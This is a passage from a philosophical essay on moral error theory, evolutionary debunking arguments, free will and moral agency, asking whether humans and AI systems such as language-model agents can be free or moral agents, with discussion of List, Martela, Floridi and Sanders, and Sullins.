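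The better explanation in the fourth step is that evaluative judgments link circumstances to useful responses. Just as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove, the judgment that we have reason to help those who help us prompts us to cooperate, whether or not it is true. This account also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring members of one's own group. Realists can hardly say that humans evolved this tendency because outsiders matter less.

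Some realists argue that evolution led humans towards moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. Evolution could have done this if value consists in something natural, such as flourishing. Animals that could tell what harmed them and their young would then have been detecting facts about value, much as they detected fires and cliffs. Street replies that realists must still explain how we could know that value consists in flourishing and not in something else.

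Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one side of the dilemma or the other is harmless, depending on whether, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If that is true, then because natural selection made parents enjoy seeing their children thrive, their belief that this is good will tend to be correct, even though they were not selected for noticing goodness. But this explanation assumes a value judgment of the kind that Street has put in doubt. She also denies that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. If a drug made us enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, she argues, the sensation itself would give us no reason to stop it, although we would still have reason to let the leg heal.

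The worry about proving too much is stronger here. Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response, that an argument that defeats realism about reasons for action also defeats realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils give us reason to believe in evolution would then depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Street says in a note that she thinks her dilemma extends to reasons for belief. That is consistent, but it makes her position harder to accept, because her case against realism relies on evidence.

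She avoids the problem by giving up the independence of value. On the constructivist view she uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has that reason would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. Broken bones are bad because natural selection made us judge them bad and that judgment holds up when we think about it. People can still make mistakes, since a man's contempt for outsiders might not survive comparison with his other beliefs. The drawback is that a torturer whose values were perfectly consistent would not be making a mistake.

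The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides opponents of realism into those who think moral judgments do not state facts, those who think moral facts depend on us, and error theorists. Ayer is in the first group and Street in the second. Neither of their views requires independent moral facts, so neither has to call ethics an illusion if there are none. The evolutionary arguments threaten ethics as a whole only if Mackie was right about what ordinary moral judgments imply.

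### From "not free" to "no ethics"

None of these arguments refers to free will. People who think humans are meat-bots often use a shorter argument, which Wilby (2023) describes and rejects in *Sinful AI*.

1. Moral concepts apply only where there is moral responsibility.
2. Moral responsibility requires libertarian free will.
3. Nobody has libertarian free will.
4. So moral concepts apply to nobody.

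Libertarians reject the third step, while Wilby rejects the second, drawing on P. F. Strawson, the father of Galen Strawson. Wilby argues that people are responsible if they are fit to take part in the practice of resenting, thanking and forgiving one another. If I sullenly push you in the back, you resent the ill will that the push expresses, and that ill will exists whether or not earlier causes determined it.

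Free-will sceptics who want to keep ethics, such as Pereboom, have to reject the first step, which seems too broad. "Guilty" plainly presupposes responsibility, but "cruel" may not, and "better" certainly does not. Someone deciding which of two charities to support can ask which would save more lives without settling whether she will deserve credit.

The other route uses the principle that "ought" implies "can".

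1. A person ought to do something only if she can do it.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything except what they actually do.
3. So, if determinism is true, it is never the case that somebody ought to have done something else.
4. A person acts wrongly only if she ought to have done something else.
5. So, if determinism is true, nobody ever acts wrongly.

Some sceptics and many ordinary people reject the first premise. Compatibilists usually reject the second. They say that a woman who kept money she had borrowed could have repaid it, in the sense that matters, if she had the money and only her own choice stopped her.

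Even if the argument works, it does not establish the error theory, which holds that people have no duties at all. If the woman does repay the loan, then she could repay it, so the principle gives no reason to deny that she ought to have done so. The argument would therefore allow that people have duties but imply, oddly, that they never fail in them. It also depends on determinism, unlike Mackie's argument.

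The inference is much easier in the opposite direction. If there are no moral facts, nobody morally deserves blame, because deserving it would be a moral fact. Krellenstein (2017), in *Moral Nihilism and its Implications*, accepts both moral nihilism and the denial of free will, and says that the lack of objective value strengthens the case against deserved punishment. He keeps a narrower idea of responsibility, under which the law may hold people responsible for conduct it could have deterred.

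### Humans and machines without moral facts

Suppose a nurse and a care robot each refuse to give a confused patient a dangerous dose. Most people would say that both did the right thing. If the error theory is true, they would be mistaken about both, because there are no moral truths. Nobody could then object that the robot only follows rules while the nurse perceives a moral truth.

Other differences between them could remain. The nurse may pity the patient and understand what the overdose would do to him and his family. Her refusal may come from inclinations that natural selection favoured, a strict mother and years on the ward, while the robot's comes from its designers and its training data. Mackie's discussion of R. M. Hare helps to explain why these differences survive. Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people care about exactly the same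 things, and saw no difference between them. Mackie disagreed, because only in the first world would anything back up what people care about, but he accepted that they could go on caring in both. Likewise, the nurse's pity can be real without a moral fact behind it, and if a robot could feel pity, the same would be true of the robot's.

Street's reasoning also applies to machines, because she says that a similar dilemma arises for any sufficiently extensive influence on our values. A language model may condemn cruelty because it learned from human writing and because its developers rewarded answers that people approved of. That process would have produced the same condemnation whether or not cruelty is really wrong, so the model's agreement with us is not independent evidence that we are right. If human moral talk contains an error, the model has probably copied it.

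A constructivist would add that a machine with values of its own might have reasons unlike ours. It could be indifferent to suffering without making a mistake, like the cannibals in Ruse and Wilson's imaginary species. Our own values would still give us strong reason to stop it from hurting people.

### What to do with moral talk

Error theorists disagree about what people should do once they accept the theory. Their advice cannot be moral advice, so it must concern what would serve people's aims. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* quotes Crispin Wright's objection that Mackie's view condemns moral talk to "bad faith", since anyone who accepts the view but keeps making moral claims seems insincere.

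Abolitionists would stop making moral judgments. Ian Hinckfuss, an abolitionist, blamed moral belief for guilt complexes and competition between egos. Fictionalists such as Joyce would treat morality as a kind of make-believe, which might still influence people's emotions to some extent. Conservationists such as Jonas Olson recommend believing the error theory in the seminar room and keeping ordinary moral beliefs everywhere else. Krellenstein suggests that people accept the values they share as good enough and be humbler about them.

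All of this assumes people have learned the truth. Elliott and Isserow (2021), in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, ask whether an ordinary person should want to learn it. They imagine Alice, who is deciding whether to help her friend Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She wants to help because she likes Bob, cares about her reputation and thinks helping is right. She also gets a warm feeling from doing what she thinks is right. She gives moral nihilism a 10 per cent chance of being true. An infallible oracle offers to tell her, free of charge, whether nihilism is true.

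If the oracle tells her that nihilism is false, she helps Bob and enjoys the feeling, as she would have done anyway. If it tells her that nihilism is true, she probably still helps him, but without the feeling. Let *y* be the value to her of helping Bob when there are no moral facts but she believes there are, and *z* the value of the best she can do when there are none and she knows it. Refusing the offer is better by 0.1 × (*y* − *z*), so she should refuse as long as *y* is greater than *z*, though the advantage may be tiny.

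According to this argument, most people would lose more than they gained by accepting nihilism. Their other interests usually favour doing what they think is right, so nihilism would not free them to do much that they want to do. They would lose the satisfaction of having done right, and the value of holding one more true belief would not make up for it.

The evidence for that satisfaction is suggestive at best. People overrate their own morality much more than their intelligence, which psychologists call the Muhammad Ali effect. Elliott and Isserow infer that people care about being good, not just about being helpful, since it is hard to keep believing you are helpful if you never help. They also cite an experiment in which Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant gave children three versions of a fairy tale. Four-year-olds enjoyed the tale more when the villain suffered more severely, while eight-year-olds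 preferred a punishment that fitted the crime. The children's enjoyment varied with their standards, but a four-year-old can enjoy a villain's suffering without thinking about what is right as such. Elliott and Isserow knew of no study that had directly tested how believing in nihilism affects people.

They allow for exceptions. People with scrupulosity, a condition that makes them agonise over trivial wrongs, might be relieved to hear that nothing is wrong, and philosophers may value the truth enough to accept the harm of believing it. For everyone else, they think that pretending morality is real, or discussing nihilism only in seminars, would reduce the harm but not remove it, because Alice might still remember the truth while holding her end of the sofa.

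Their calculation concerns only what is good for Alice. It is least convincing when acting morally means doing something she would much rather not do, such as returning a wallet full of cash that nobody saw her pick up. In that case, the oracle's news might benefit her a good deal, but the wallet's owner would lose the cash.

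## The view that mechanism is compatible with free will in both

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that humans are machines and that they have free will. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), in a passage quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?*, he describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them "a mindless mechanism, a largely autonomous micro-robot", with no extra ingredient. The cells contain smaller machinery, and he told Big Think that "We're robots, made of robots, made of robots". McElvery, in *Dennett on Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reports that Dennett enjoyed a *Dilbert* cartoon in which humans are "moist robots" with no free will, although he agreed only that they are robots.

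Anyone who believes that humans are free must accept that a whole can do what its parts cannot, so they can't rule out free will in an AI system because it consists only of simple operations on numbers. Sceptics use the parity argument to deny free will to both humans and machines, while compatibilists use it to argue that both could have it. Compatibilists still have to say which arrangements of mindless parts make a free agent, since a toaster is also made of mindless parts but isn't free.

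Compatibilism is the most popular view of free will among philosophers. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions. Of the 1,758 who responded to the question in PhilPapers' *Free will*, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, about 19 per cent favoured libertarianism and 11 per cent favoured no free will. The question did not mention machines, though, and a compatibilist can consistently think that no existing machine is free.

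Compatibilists usually begin by asking what people want from free will. Dennett saw no need for what he called "moral levitation", which Prospect's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back, Daniel Dennett, £25* explains as total freedom from every physical and social influence. Judges distinguish a planned killing from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the killer could break the laws of nature or had chosen his own character. Compatibilists think that responsibility requires only the kind of freedom that this distinction marks.

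### The intentional stance

Dennett also offered a way to tell which systems are agents. We can predict how a dropped clock will fall from physics alone. To predict that it will ring at seven, we assume that it works as its makers designed it to. To predict a chess program's move, it is usually best to suppose that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose sensibly. In this last method, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, we explain something by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

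In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Christian List, the philosopher who has done most to extend this approach to AI, gives an example of why we need it. He asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross, and both succeed. Anyone can see that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there, but a physicist would have great difficulty stating what the two journeys have in common, because the nerve impulses, muscle movements and traffic are all different.

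For Dennett, anything that we can usefully and extensively predict by taking the intentional stance is an agent by definition. This makes agency seem to depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List instead treats the stance's success as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move. This version is easier to accept, but if agency is a real property, a system could seem to have it and still lack it, so a useful explanation alone can't settle whether the system is an agent.

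### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, forthcoming in *Synthese*, List says that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions.

1. It has intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning that there is more than one thing it could do.
3. It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

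List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be or a ranking of outcomes. Language models may have neither. A model can give different answers to the same question when someone rephrases it, which suggests that it is only continuing text in a statistically likely way. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs might be useful for predicting text, so a model trained only to predict might acquire them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 finding that language models represented places and dates in a consistent form. This is evidence of something like beliefs, but weaker evidence of desires, because a system can represent how things are without wanting anything.

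List thinks that taking the intentional stance towards an agent involves assuming that it has alternative possibilities. A political scientist who explains why a woman voted Green assumes that she had several parties to choose from, compared them by what she cared about and picked one. If she could only ever have done one thing, he argues, this explanation makes no sense. The same goes for someone who asks why a self-driving car went through a junction rather than stopping.

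Dennett disputed this condition in some of his work. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly refused to take back his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett took this to be a free act even if Luther truly couldn't have acted otherwise. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values, which he was unwilling to do.

The third condition needs an account of causes. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. According to List, her intention is the difference-making cause of the movement if two counterfactuals are true.

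1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised her arm.

Her intention seems to pass. The exact pattern of activity in her neurons probably fails the first test, because if a few neurons had fired slightly differently, she would still have intended to vote yes and her arm would still have gone up. List concludes that the intention explains the action better than the precise brain state does, even though the intention is nothing more than some brain state or other.

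A machine could pass the same test. Suppose an AI agent buys a coach ticket because its goal is to travel as cheaply as possible. If its goal had been speed, it would have bought a train ticket. If the same goal had been stored in slightly different numbers, the agent would still have chosen the coach. In that case the goal controls the purchase. Engineers would have to check whether a real agent works like this, since its choice might instead depend on incidental wording in the request.

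None of these conditions requires an agent to be unpredictable. List's friends know that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and this does not make him less free. It therefore does not matter whether Bringsjord's robot PERI could surprise its programmers. Its simple hold-or-drop routine fails the conditions because we can explain it without attributing beliefs and desires to the robot.

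### How a determined system can have open options

The second condition is the hardest to reconcile with determinism. If the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, nobody ever seems to have an alternative. Many compatibilists reply that "she could have done otherwise" only means "she would have done otherwise if she had tried". List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, considers this too weak. A man with a deep obsession may be psychologically unable even to try to leave the house. It can still be true that he would get outside if he tried, but we would not normally say that he can leave.

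List wants a real possibility of doing otherwise, and he looks for it at the level at which we describe agents. A very simple system might have two possible micro-states, *a* and *b*, each specifying every physical detail. Both count as "deliberating" when we describe the system as an agent. The system's laws always take *a* to a state that counts as helping and *b* to one that counts as refusing.

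| Micro-level | Agent's level |
|---|---|
| *a*, which must lead to *c* | deliberating, then helping |
| *b*, which must lead to *d* | deliberating, then refusing |

List defines a system as deterministic if any two of its possible histories that are the same up to some time also stay the same afterwards. The system here is deterministic at the physical micro-level, where one history begins with *a*, the other begins with *b*, and each beginning has only one continuation. The same system is indeterministic at the agent's level, because both histories begin with deliberating and then diverge.

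Nothing supernatural has happened, because the agent's state, in List's terms, supervenes on the physical state, which means it can't change unless something physical changes. But several physical states can realise the same agent state, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. List's own model, a grid of dots, has more states and more moments but works on the same principle.

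The argument for incompatibilism therefore needs the extra assumption that if only one future is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent. List denies this. He thinks we should use our best theories of human behaviour to determine what agents can do, and these theories describe people as having options.

List finds support in ordinary speech. The linguist Angelika Kratzer pointed out that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. List argues that someone who says Brutus could have spared Caesar means that he could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in Rome.

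### Whether the openness is only ignorance

The usual objection is that the alternatives in this system are an illusion. If it is in state *a*, it will help, and we think it might refuse only because the description "deliberating" leaves out the fact that settles what it will do. A reader of *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, on The Brains Blog, compared this to the weather. Even with temperature, pressure and wind readings from every square metre of the earth, we could not be certain whether it will rain tomorrow, but nobody infers that the atmosphere has several futures open to it, because the uncertainty comes from incomplete readings.

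List gives three answers.

1. Science deals with many levels, and if the best theory at one level needs some feature to explain things, we should treat that feature as real. Economists don't doubt that unemployment exists because physics never mentions it.
2. The objection only repeats that the micro-level is deterministic, which List has already granted. Indeterminism at the agent's level means that the agent's state does not fix what comes next, and this is true whatever the micro-state does.
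3. There may be no bottom level to appeal to. List and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

The second answer is correct about the definition, but a critic can accept the definition and ask why this kind of openness should matter to responsibility. The third describes a hypothetical world, so it need not trouble someone who thinks our world has a bottom level. List's case therefore depends mostly on the first answer, which is reasonable, though theories of choice might need only the options that people believe they have. List replies that economists distinguish the options people notice from those really available to them. They do, but an available option in economics may just be one that a person would get if she chose it, which is close to the reading of "could" that List rejected as too weak.

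List argues that an open future need not be a random one, because a state of mind can leave two actions possible and still make only one of them reasonable. Even if Luther's state of mind was consistent with both recanting and standing firm, it need not have been a fluke that he stood firm, just as a menu of ten dishes doesn't make a diner's choice random. This also separates Luther from the weather, which has no goals and so fails the first condition however many futures are open to it.

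Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, makes the more damaging criticism that List's definition of possibility assumes incompatibilism is false. On that definition, an action is possible for an agent if it is consistent with the agent's past, described at the agent's level. But incompatibilists think the physical past also limits what agents can do. On Birch's view, List has stated compatibilism precisely but has not argued for it.

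Birch then builds an argument against List out of List's own materials. Applied to the simple system, it goes like this.

1. The system is in state *a*, and it cannot do anything about that now.
2. It can't change the law that *a* leads to *c*.
3. Nor can it change the fact that *c* counts as helping.
4. Together these facts entail that it helps.
5. So it cannot do anything but help.

List has called arguments of this type a category mistake, because they mix physical facts with claims about what agents can do. Birch replies that we mix them all the time. For example, "I cannot stop a virus mutating" makes sense, although a mutation is a physical event. He admits that a compatibilist can still avoid the conclusion by denying that an action must be physically possible to be possible for an agent, though that is a lot to deny. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches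 a conclusion like Birch's with a probabilistic model, and *Compatibilist Libertarianism* also argues that physical facts bear on what an agent can do.

Machines make the difficulty easier to see. Nobody can record the full physical state of a person who is making up her mind, so in practice "deliberating" is the best description we have. Engineers can often save the complete state of a program, run it again and watch it make the same choice. If List is right, this should not count against the program's freedom, since its options depend on the best description of it as an agent. Many people will feel that it does count, but they would then have to explain why a person would become less free if someone invented a good enough brain scanner.

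List would give up the claim that people have free will if psychologists found laws under which a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances allowed only one action. He doubts they will find such laws, because upbringing, genes and income have so far explained only part of the variation in what people do.

### Responding to reasons

Other compatibilists avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that a person could have done otherwise. They draw on a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one such example, a man votes for a candidate he likes. Unknown to him, a device in his head would have made him vote the same way if he had begun to waver, but he never wavers, so it never switches on. He couldn't have voted otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible for his vote.

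John Martin Fischer, the critic of Sapolsky, and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that actually produced an action responds to reasons. To find out, we imagine the same process facing different reasons for and against the action, and consider what would have happened. The process must be able to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. It must also be able to act on reasons, but a single imaginable case in which it would act on a good enough reason to do otherwise is sufficient. This second standard is lower because weak-willed people often see what they should do, fail to do it and are still to blame.

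Suppose a shop gives no refunds after thirty days. A customer asks for one late, on day forty, because the shop had sent her parcel to the wrong address, and the clerk refuses. If he can see why the shop's mistake is a better excuse than forgetting, and would have paid if he had known the law required it, then he was responding to reasons, however badly, and he is responsible for the refusal even if determinism is true. He is not responsible if some compulsion would have made him refuse every request, no matter what anybody told him.

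Suppose an AI agent turns her down. This is easier to test, because the shop can send the same agent a thousand versions of her letter. If the agent pays when the law requires it and refuses when the customer simply forgot, it does what the clerk does. If it also pays anyone who writes in capital letters, its pattern of decisions no longer makes sense as a response to reasons. The agent might still follow reasons most of the time, as people do even when a good lunch makes them more generous, so the result is a matter of degree.

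Recognising moral reasons is a harder test. The shop's owner might tell both of them to keep elderly customers waiting until they give up. The clerk could object that this is cruel. If the agent objected too, testers would have to find out whether it was responding to the cruelty or to certain words in the instruction. They could describe the same scheme in bland business language, or a harmless delay in sinister terms. An agent that got all these cases right would, as far as its behaviour could show, recognise moral reasons. Some philosophers would insist that it must also understand or feel why cruelty matters, which Fischer and Ravizza's test does not directly check.

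It is also unclear what counts as the same process. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions and the agent starts paying everyone, the old process may have responded to a new reason, or the shop may have replaced it with another. Critics raise a similar question about people, but a shop can't normally replace a clerk's motives overnight. Fischer and Ravizza add that the process must be the agent's own, which depends partly on its history. This condition brings in the manipulation cases that opponents use against compatibilism.

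An agent doesn't need a brain to pass the test. Kendy Hess has used it to argue that corporations act freely, since they have their own ways of weighing reasons. List reaches the same conclusion with his three conditions.

### Whether language-model agents already have free will

In 2025, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued that some AI systems already meet List's conditions. According to the abstract in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he considered language models that other software equips with memory, planning and the ability to act. His main examples were Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. These agents set themselves goals, plan how to reach them and adjust the plans when something goes wrong. Martela claimed that the only workable way to explain the behavior of both is to suppose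 that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* adds that he thinks this applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

Martela calls what they have functional free will. A system has it if an outside observer cannot make sense of its behaviour without assuming that it chooses freely. He contrasts this with physical free will, in which intentions would alter the chain of physical causes, and he does not claim that Voyager has physical free will or is conscious.

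List agrees with much of this but would drop the word "functional", which suggests that there is a better, physical kind of free will that machines lack. On his view there is no physical kind, in humans or in anything else, because free will exists only at the level of agents. He is also more cautious than Martela, since he offers a test but does not claim that today's systems pass it.

The caution seems justified. Martela's case rests on interpreting two examples, one of them fictional, and "only" is a strong word. A programmer could explain much of Voyager's behavior by describing the loop in which it proposes a task, attempts it and checks the result. But this would not explain why it looked for iron rather than wood on a particular occasion, and the natural way to explain that is to mention its current goal. Martela has at least shown that the ordinary vocabulary of choice is useful for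 describing such agents. Whether it is indispensable depends on how they work internally, which his argument deliberately does not address.

List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser is clearly the better explanation, as it is with people. A chess computer fails this test. We can describe it as considering every legal move, scoring them and choosing the best one, but List argues that we can describe it equally well as a rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board, with no mention of choice. A thermostat fails for the same reason.

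This works for the thermostat, but the chess computer is a harder case. A complete list of positions and replies would be far too long for anyone to write down, and the short version of the rule, "play the move with the highest score", reintroduces the goal. List acknowledges the point in a footnote. He could concede that a chess computer has a very thin freedom, since he allows that free will may come in degrees. The example also shows how much his test depends on which explanations are practical. A being with unlimited time and memory might not need the intentional stance to explain chess computers, Voyager or us. List can say that the stance was only ever evidence of free will, but then he needs to explain what such a being would miss.

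Another objection is that AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see them as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise, rather than as acting on their own. List answers that a system, like an animal that hibernates, can exercise free will while it is active and not while it waits. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and handles threats that nobody defined in advance. The objection has become weaker as agents have taken on long tasks after a single instruction. Acting without a prompt is also not a very good test of freedom, because an employee who works only when her boss gives her a task still makes choices while she does it.

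### Why free will is not enough for responsibility

Even if Voyager, or a more capable successor, has free will in List's sense, it does not follow that anybody should blame it. List uses "free will" descriptively, to mean that we can explain something as an agent making choices. Responsibility is normative, since it concerns how we ought to treat the agent. It requires free will, because an agent that never chooses anything has no conduct to judge. It also requires moral cognition, so a chimpanzee that freely steals a banana is not to blame.

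Martela agrees that free will is one condition among several, but he draws a more practical conclusion. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that his result makes it more possible to blame an AI for what it did and to teach it to behave better. He compares the AI to a dog that attacks a child. We scold and train the dog, but its owner remains responsible, and he thinks that a drone's developers likewise bear the main responsibility for what it does. The comparison suggests that he means blame that is useful rather than deserved, because few people believe that a dog deserves to suffer for biting.

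*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List's account blurs the difference between functional autonomy and the free will that responsibility requires. It warns that companies could escape blame by pointing to their products' free choices. The paper sets a higher standard, under which an agent must be able to revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values. It holds that this presupposes consciousness and attitudes such as resentment. No present AI system has robust free will by this standard.

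The charge of blurring is not quite fair, since List himself separates free will from responsibility. The warning is more persuasive, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to preserve his distinction when they tell a court that the machine chose freely. The standard is also a problem, because most people rarely revise their ultimate ends, and Galen Strawson's regress applies to them when they do. If ordinary adults meet the standard anyway, it can't require them to have created themselves, so a machine's unchosen starting point would not by itself prevent the machine from meeting it.

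## The view that moral agency does not need free will

Compatibilists and libertarians disagree about what free will is, but most of them think that a moral agent needs it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that it does not. They defended a "mind-less morality", in which something can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. They wanted to discuss the good and harm that software does without first settling whether it has a mind.

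Their method relies on levels of abstraction, an idea they adapted from computer science. A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables, which are variables that each stand for some feature of a thing. People talking about the same used car may use different levels. A collector asks how many owners it has had, a mechanic asks whether the engine is original, and an insurer asks what the spare parts cost.

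Floridi and Sanders argue that we must specify which observables we are using before we can say whether something is an agent. Given those observables, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria.

1. Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to something outside it.
3. Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

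An ordinary thermostat is interactive, because it measures the temperature and switches on the heater, but it is neither autonomous nor adaptive. Bringsjord's robot PERI would also fail to meet all three requirements if its hold-or-drop routine never changed. Autonomy here is a modest requirement that does not involve choosing one's own values.

### One machine at two levels

Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie built it from matchboxes and beads around 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the moves it can make. To choose a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the right box. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead picked for each move. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win.

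Suppose a box contains one red, one blue and one green bead, so Menace plays each move with probability 1/3. If it plays red and wins, the box then has four red beads out of six, and the probability of red rises to 2/3. If it plays red and loses, the only red bead is removed and Menace never plays red from that position again, and after enough games with these changes it stops losing.

Someone who watches a whole tournament without seeing the boxes will find that Menace responds to its opponent's moves, that those moves do not determine its responses, and that its play changes over time. The rule it uses to choose moves seems to have changed. At this level, Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent.

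Someone who can see the boxes and the operator's instructions will count the beads as part of Menace's state. The rule is then the same in every game: draw a bead, play the move, and add or remove beads according to the result. Only the number of beads changes, so at this level Menace is not adaptive and is therefore a mechanism, not an agent.

Sullins, whose view builds on this one, notes that at a low enough level an observer would see only the mechanical operations of our bodies and could not call even us agents. Describing someone as a meat-bot could then be accurate at that level without ruling out that the person is an agent at another.

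Christian List also thinks that agency appears only at some levels, but he uses our best theories to choose the level. Floridi and Sanders agree that some levels are better than others, for instance because they explain more. That is a problem for them, because the boxes and instructions explain Menace's play better than the tournament results do. They answer that users of most commercial software cannot see its code, so a level that hides the code is appropriate for those users. But then moral agency would oddly depend on who has seen the code. If a company published its program's code, the program would stop being an agent, at least for anyone who read the code.

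*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a related objection by comparing the user's level with the designer's. Some artificial agents run on a fixed table of rules, and their designer can see that nothing they do will modify it. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

### A threshold for good and evil

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two carers, H and W, on a hospital's security camera. Both collect information about a patient, revise their plans and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other artificial, but the camera does not show which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell the human from the artificial carer at this level of detail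 should accept both as moral agents.

To judge whether an agent is good or evil, they use a threshold function, which turns the values of the observables into a single value, such as a number. The agent is good if this value always stays within an agreed tolerance, and evil if any of its actions pushes the value outside it. For an email filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 2 per cent, a filter that missorts 1 per cent is good and one that missorts 3 per cent is evil. For a hospital thermostat that also monitors patients, the value could measure how far their well-being is from what it should be.

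Humans have to use their own ethical judgment to choose the function and the tolerance. The method makes that judgment precise enough to check but cannot replace it. A filter could stay well below 2 per cent and still block the one message telling a patient that a kidney is available, and somebody would have to decide whether that message should count for more than the rest.

The method also gives some strange results. Floridi and Sanders imagine a commercial game that uses something like Menace as the player's opponent. They say the software behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable period of learning, since players would win too easily and the game might fail in the market. Most people would call that software defective rather than unethical.

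### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility, which people often confuse. In their view, an agent is accountable for an action if it is the source of the action and the action is morally good or evil. To be responsible, and so open to praise or blame, it must also have the right intentional states. They think that a machine can be accountable, but that it would be ridiculous to blame one. Stahl describes a bolder argument for ascribing responsibility itself to computers, as a practical solution where nobody can reduce the computers' actions to human ones.

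Floridi and Sanders give the human example of Oedipus, who tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but unknowingly did both. They consider him the source of these evils but not to blame for them. Similarly, people can repair harmful software, disconnect it from the network or delete it without deciding that it deserves this. Floridi and Sanders compare such repairs to raising the banks of a river that floods, which nobody regards as punishing the river.

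They reply briefly to the objection that machines are not free. They say that an artificial agent is non-deterministic at the chosen level and could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. This would not satisfy Bringsjord. Menace's options seem open because the operator draws beads at random and the spectator cannot see how many there are, and neither chance nor the spectator's ignorance gives Menace a free choice. But their theory does not depend on this reply, since it does not make free will a condition of moral agency.

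### Sullins's three requirements

Sullins considers a robot a moral agent only if it is autonomous, its behaviour seems intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

Sullins uses "autonomous" as engineers do, to mean that no other agent directly controls the machine. A robot vacuum that works out its own route across the floor is autonomous in this sense, but a Mars rover or a Predator drone is not if a human operator makes its major decisions. Sullins seriously doubts that humans have any more radical kind of autonomy.

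Sullins counts a robot's behaviour as intentional if it is so complex that people have to explain it by supposing the robot is disposed to do good or harm. He does not require the robot to have intentions in any deeper sense, because he thinks these would be hard to prove even in humans.

A position of responsibility is a role with duties. A robot is in one if people can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming it has a duty to somebody. For example, a robot carer might let an elderly patient sleep through lunch but wake her for her heart pills. If the best explanation is that it "believes" it must look after her health, the robot is in a position of responsibility. The belief can be only apparent, as long as it guides how the robot responds to moral problems. Sullins uses "responsibility" to mean having a duty, whereas Floridi and Sanders use it to mean being open to blame.

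Humans may lack robust free will too, so Sullins requires only that the parties to an interaction appear from it to have comparable levels of intention and free will. A nurse and a robot carer could then both be moral agents, whatever philosophers conclude about free will.

Sullins's requirements exclude some unlikely candidates for moral agency. Bacteria in a hospital ward interact with patients, multiply on their own and evolve resistance to antibiotics, so the population seems to be an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. It also seems to be a moral agent, because it can kill people. Sullins can exclude it because we can explain what bacteria do without crediting them with duties.

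Sullins is less clear about understanding. He allows the carer's beliefs to be merely apparent, but he also wants its programming to be complex enough that it understands its role. A language model that has learned to talk and act like a devoted nurse may qualify as a moral agent if apparent understanding is enough. If the understanding has to be real, he needs an account of machine minds, which his approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

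Sullins supports his view by comparing robots to guide dogs. People praise both the trainer and the dog, so they do not always reserve moral praise for the human who prepared the helper. But he also says that dogs probably have some sort of consciousness, which may be part of why people praise guide dogs but not white canes.

### Whether "moral agent" still means the same thing

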